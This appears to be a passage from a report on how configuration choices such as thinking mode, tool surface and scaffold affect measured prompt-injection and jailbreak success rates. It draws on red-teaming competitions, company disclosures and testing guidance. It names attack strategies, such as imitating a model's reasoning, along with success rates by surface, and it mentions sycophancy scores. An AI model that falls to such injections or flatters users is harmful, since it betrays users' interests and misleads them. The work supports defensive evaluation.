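The competition's organisers also ran ten of the 13 models with thinking off, to be fair to models without a thinking mode. The most successful strategy overall was to imitate a model's own reasoning, and Dziemian and colleagues say it's unclear how well this would work on models that do reason. An operator who uses thinking therefore can't rely on most of the published rates.

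They reran a selection of previously successful attacks on Kimi K2 with and without thinking. The attacks succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without, the opposite of the effect that Deng and colleagues found in Qwen-Flash. But the thinking and non-thinking versions of Kimi K2 probably have different weights, so thinking may not have caused the difference.

Dziemian and colleagues planned to test models both ways in the next round. Gray Swan has held several rounds since, the latest in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a newer Gray Swan contest against agents in the software that companies sell. Such a contest should reveal more about real products, but it will be harder to tell whether a result comes from the model or the software around it.

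### What companies and testers publish

VentureBeat compared what four companies had published about injection by spring 2026:

| Company and model | Where it tested injection | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, desktop, browser and other tools | Attack success rates, including against attackers who adapt |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors, which link the model to outside services | A robustness score against known attacks |
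| Google, Gemini 3 | No published injection test | A statement that resistance had improved |
| Meta, Llama | AgentDojo | Attack success rates with and without added safeguards |

These results can't be ranked. OpenAI's robustness score fell from 0.998 for the previous model to 0.963. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, but those attacks were already known and covered one surface. Meta's attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 1.75% when it added safeguards, so that result mainly tests the safeguards. Anthropic published the highest attack success rates because it had tested the most surfaces with strong attackers. A buyer who chose the company with the lowest published rate would be rewarding less testing.

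Many general safety tests still use one mode. *aiXamine* (2026), a collection of safety and security tests, runs almost everything at temperature 0 and gives each model most prompts only once. It says this reflects real use, where a person asks a question once. Running each prompt once is reasonable for estimating an average, but it can't show how often the answer to one prompt would change.

Incomplete reporting makes safety test results hard to reuse. Pape and colleagues found that few of about 35,000 machine-learning papers named the program that ran the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its developers sometimes couldn't reproduce the success rates given in the papers that introduced the attacks. A report should also include the prompt given to the judge that rates the responses. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026)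 varied only this prompt and found that the share of DeepSeek V3's responses rated harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests that companies report which configuration they tested and which contexts remain untested. Listing the untested contexts would be especially useful for prompt injection, because a buyer could then tell a context where attacks failed from one where nobody tried them.

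### Official guidance

The UK, the US, several other countries and the European Union cooperate on AI testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 the network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside testers. The guide advises them to test a model under the conditions in which people will use it, as far as is practical. It also advises them to make results comparable between models, but adds that how strictly to standardise the settings depends on the purpose of the test.

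In the Gray Swan competition, turning thinking off made the models easier to compare but made the test less like products that run with thinking on.

The guidance excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't directly cover most injection tests. It notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have external validity, meaning the results hold in real-world conditions. That requirement is a reason not to test only a mode that few people use, but it doesn't specify which modes to test.

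In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide that does cover agent systems. The guide is voluntary and limited to automated benchmarks, though CAISI expected to write others. NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI, has also proposed statistical methods for calculating the uncertainty of test results. It is unclear whether any of these bodies has specified which configurations an injection test should include.

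Competitions partly fill this gap. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the Gray Swan data to improve its security tests.

### Whether testing more modes is worth the cost

Ten settings with two values each give 1,024 configurations, and settings such as personas have no fixed number of values, so nobody can test every configuration. But a fractional design needs only a small share of them, and a company can skip combinations that its product doesn't allow. Choosing which personas or tasks to include is harder, because their effects on one model are a poor guide to their effects on another. A company can at least test the system prompts it uses.

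A tester who can test only one mode should usually choose the default, since most people use it. In the invented example, however, the default receives 60% of the attacks but accounts for only a quarter of the successes. Something similar could happen in a real product. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it controlled a desktop and 8.9% when it used other tools. If the desktop mode had few users, a test that left it out would have missed the model's weakest setting. Defaults also change, as Anthropic's API default for thinking did.

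Some settings have little effect on average. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that several models' jailbreak success rates differed by less than 1.5 points between sampling configurations. A tester who needs only the average could reasonably skip these settings. But the configurations often disagreed about which prompts succeeded, with a median agreement of 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Salinas and Morstatter found the same pattern when they added a space to the end of ChatGPT's prompts. Accuracy went from 78.6% to 78.4%, but more than 500 of 11,000 answers changed. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) therefore proposes estimating a success probability for each question across many wordings and studying the distribution of those probabilities.

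A small average change can also hide large effects on particular models. Gringras ran the models inside three scaffolds, which are programs that manage a model's work, for example by splitting a question into parts. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than 2 points, and the third lowered it by 7.3 points. But on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. *AgentS4D* likewise found that an agent's safety depends on the combination of model and surrounding software. A company that has chosen its model therefore needs the result for that model rather than the average.

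Improving the attacker often changes the success rate more than switching modes does. CAISI's new attacks raised the rate by 70 percentage points, and Gray Swan's stronger coding attacker multiplied the rate for Claude Opus 5 by 34, so with a fixed budget it makes sense to improve the attacks before adding modes. Success rates still differ between modes under strong attack, though, and the weaker mode can vary by model. The competition's human attackers succeeded more often on average against tool-using agents (4.8%) than against desktop agents (3.1%), but against Claude Opus 4.5 they succeeded more often on the desktop (1.1%) than with tool use (0.6%).

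A tester can also run a strong attack in every mode, which takes little extra work once the attack exists. Modes where it succeeds need fixing. For the other modes, the tester can use the remaining budget on attacks designed for each one, starting with those where a hijacked model could do the most damage.
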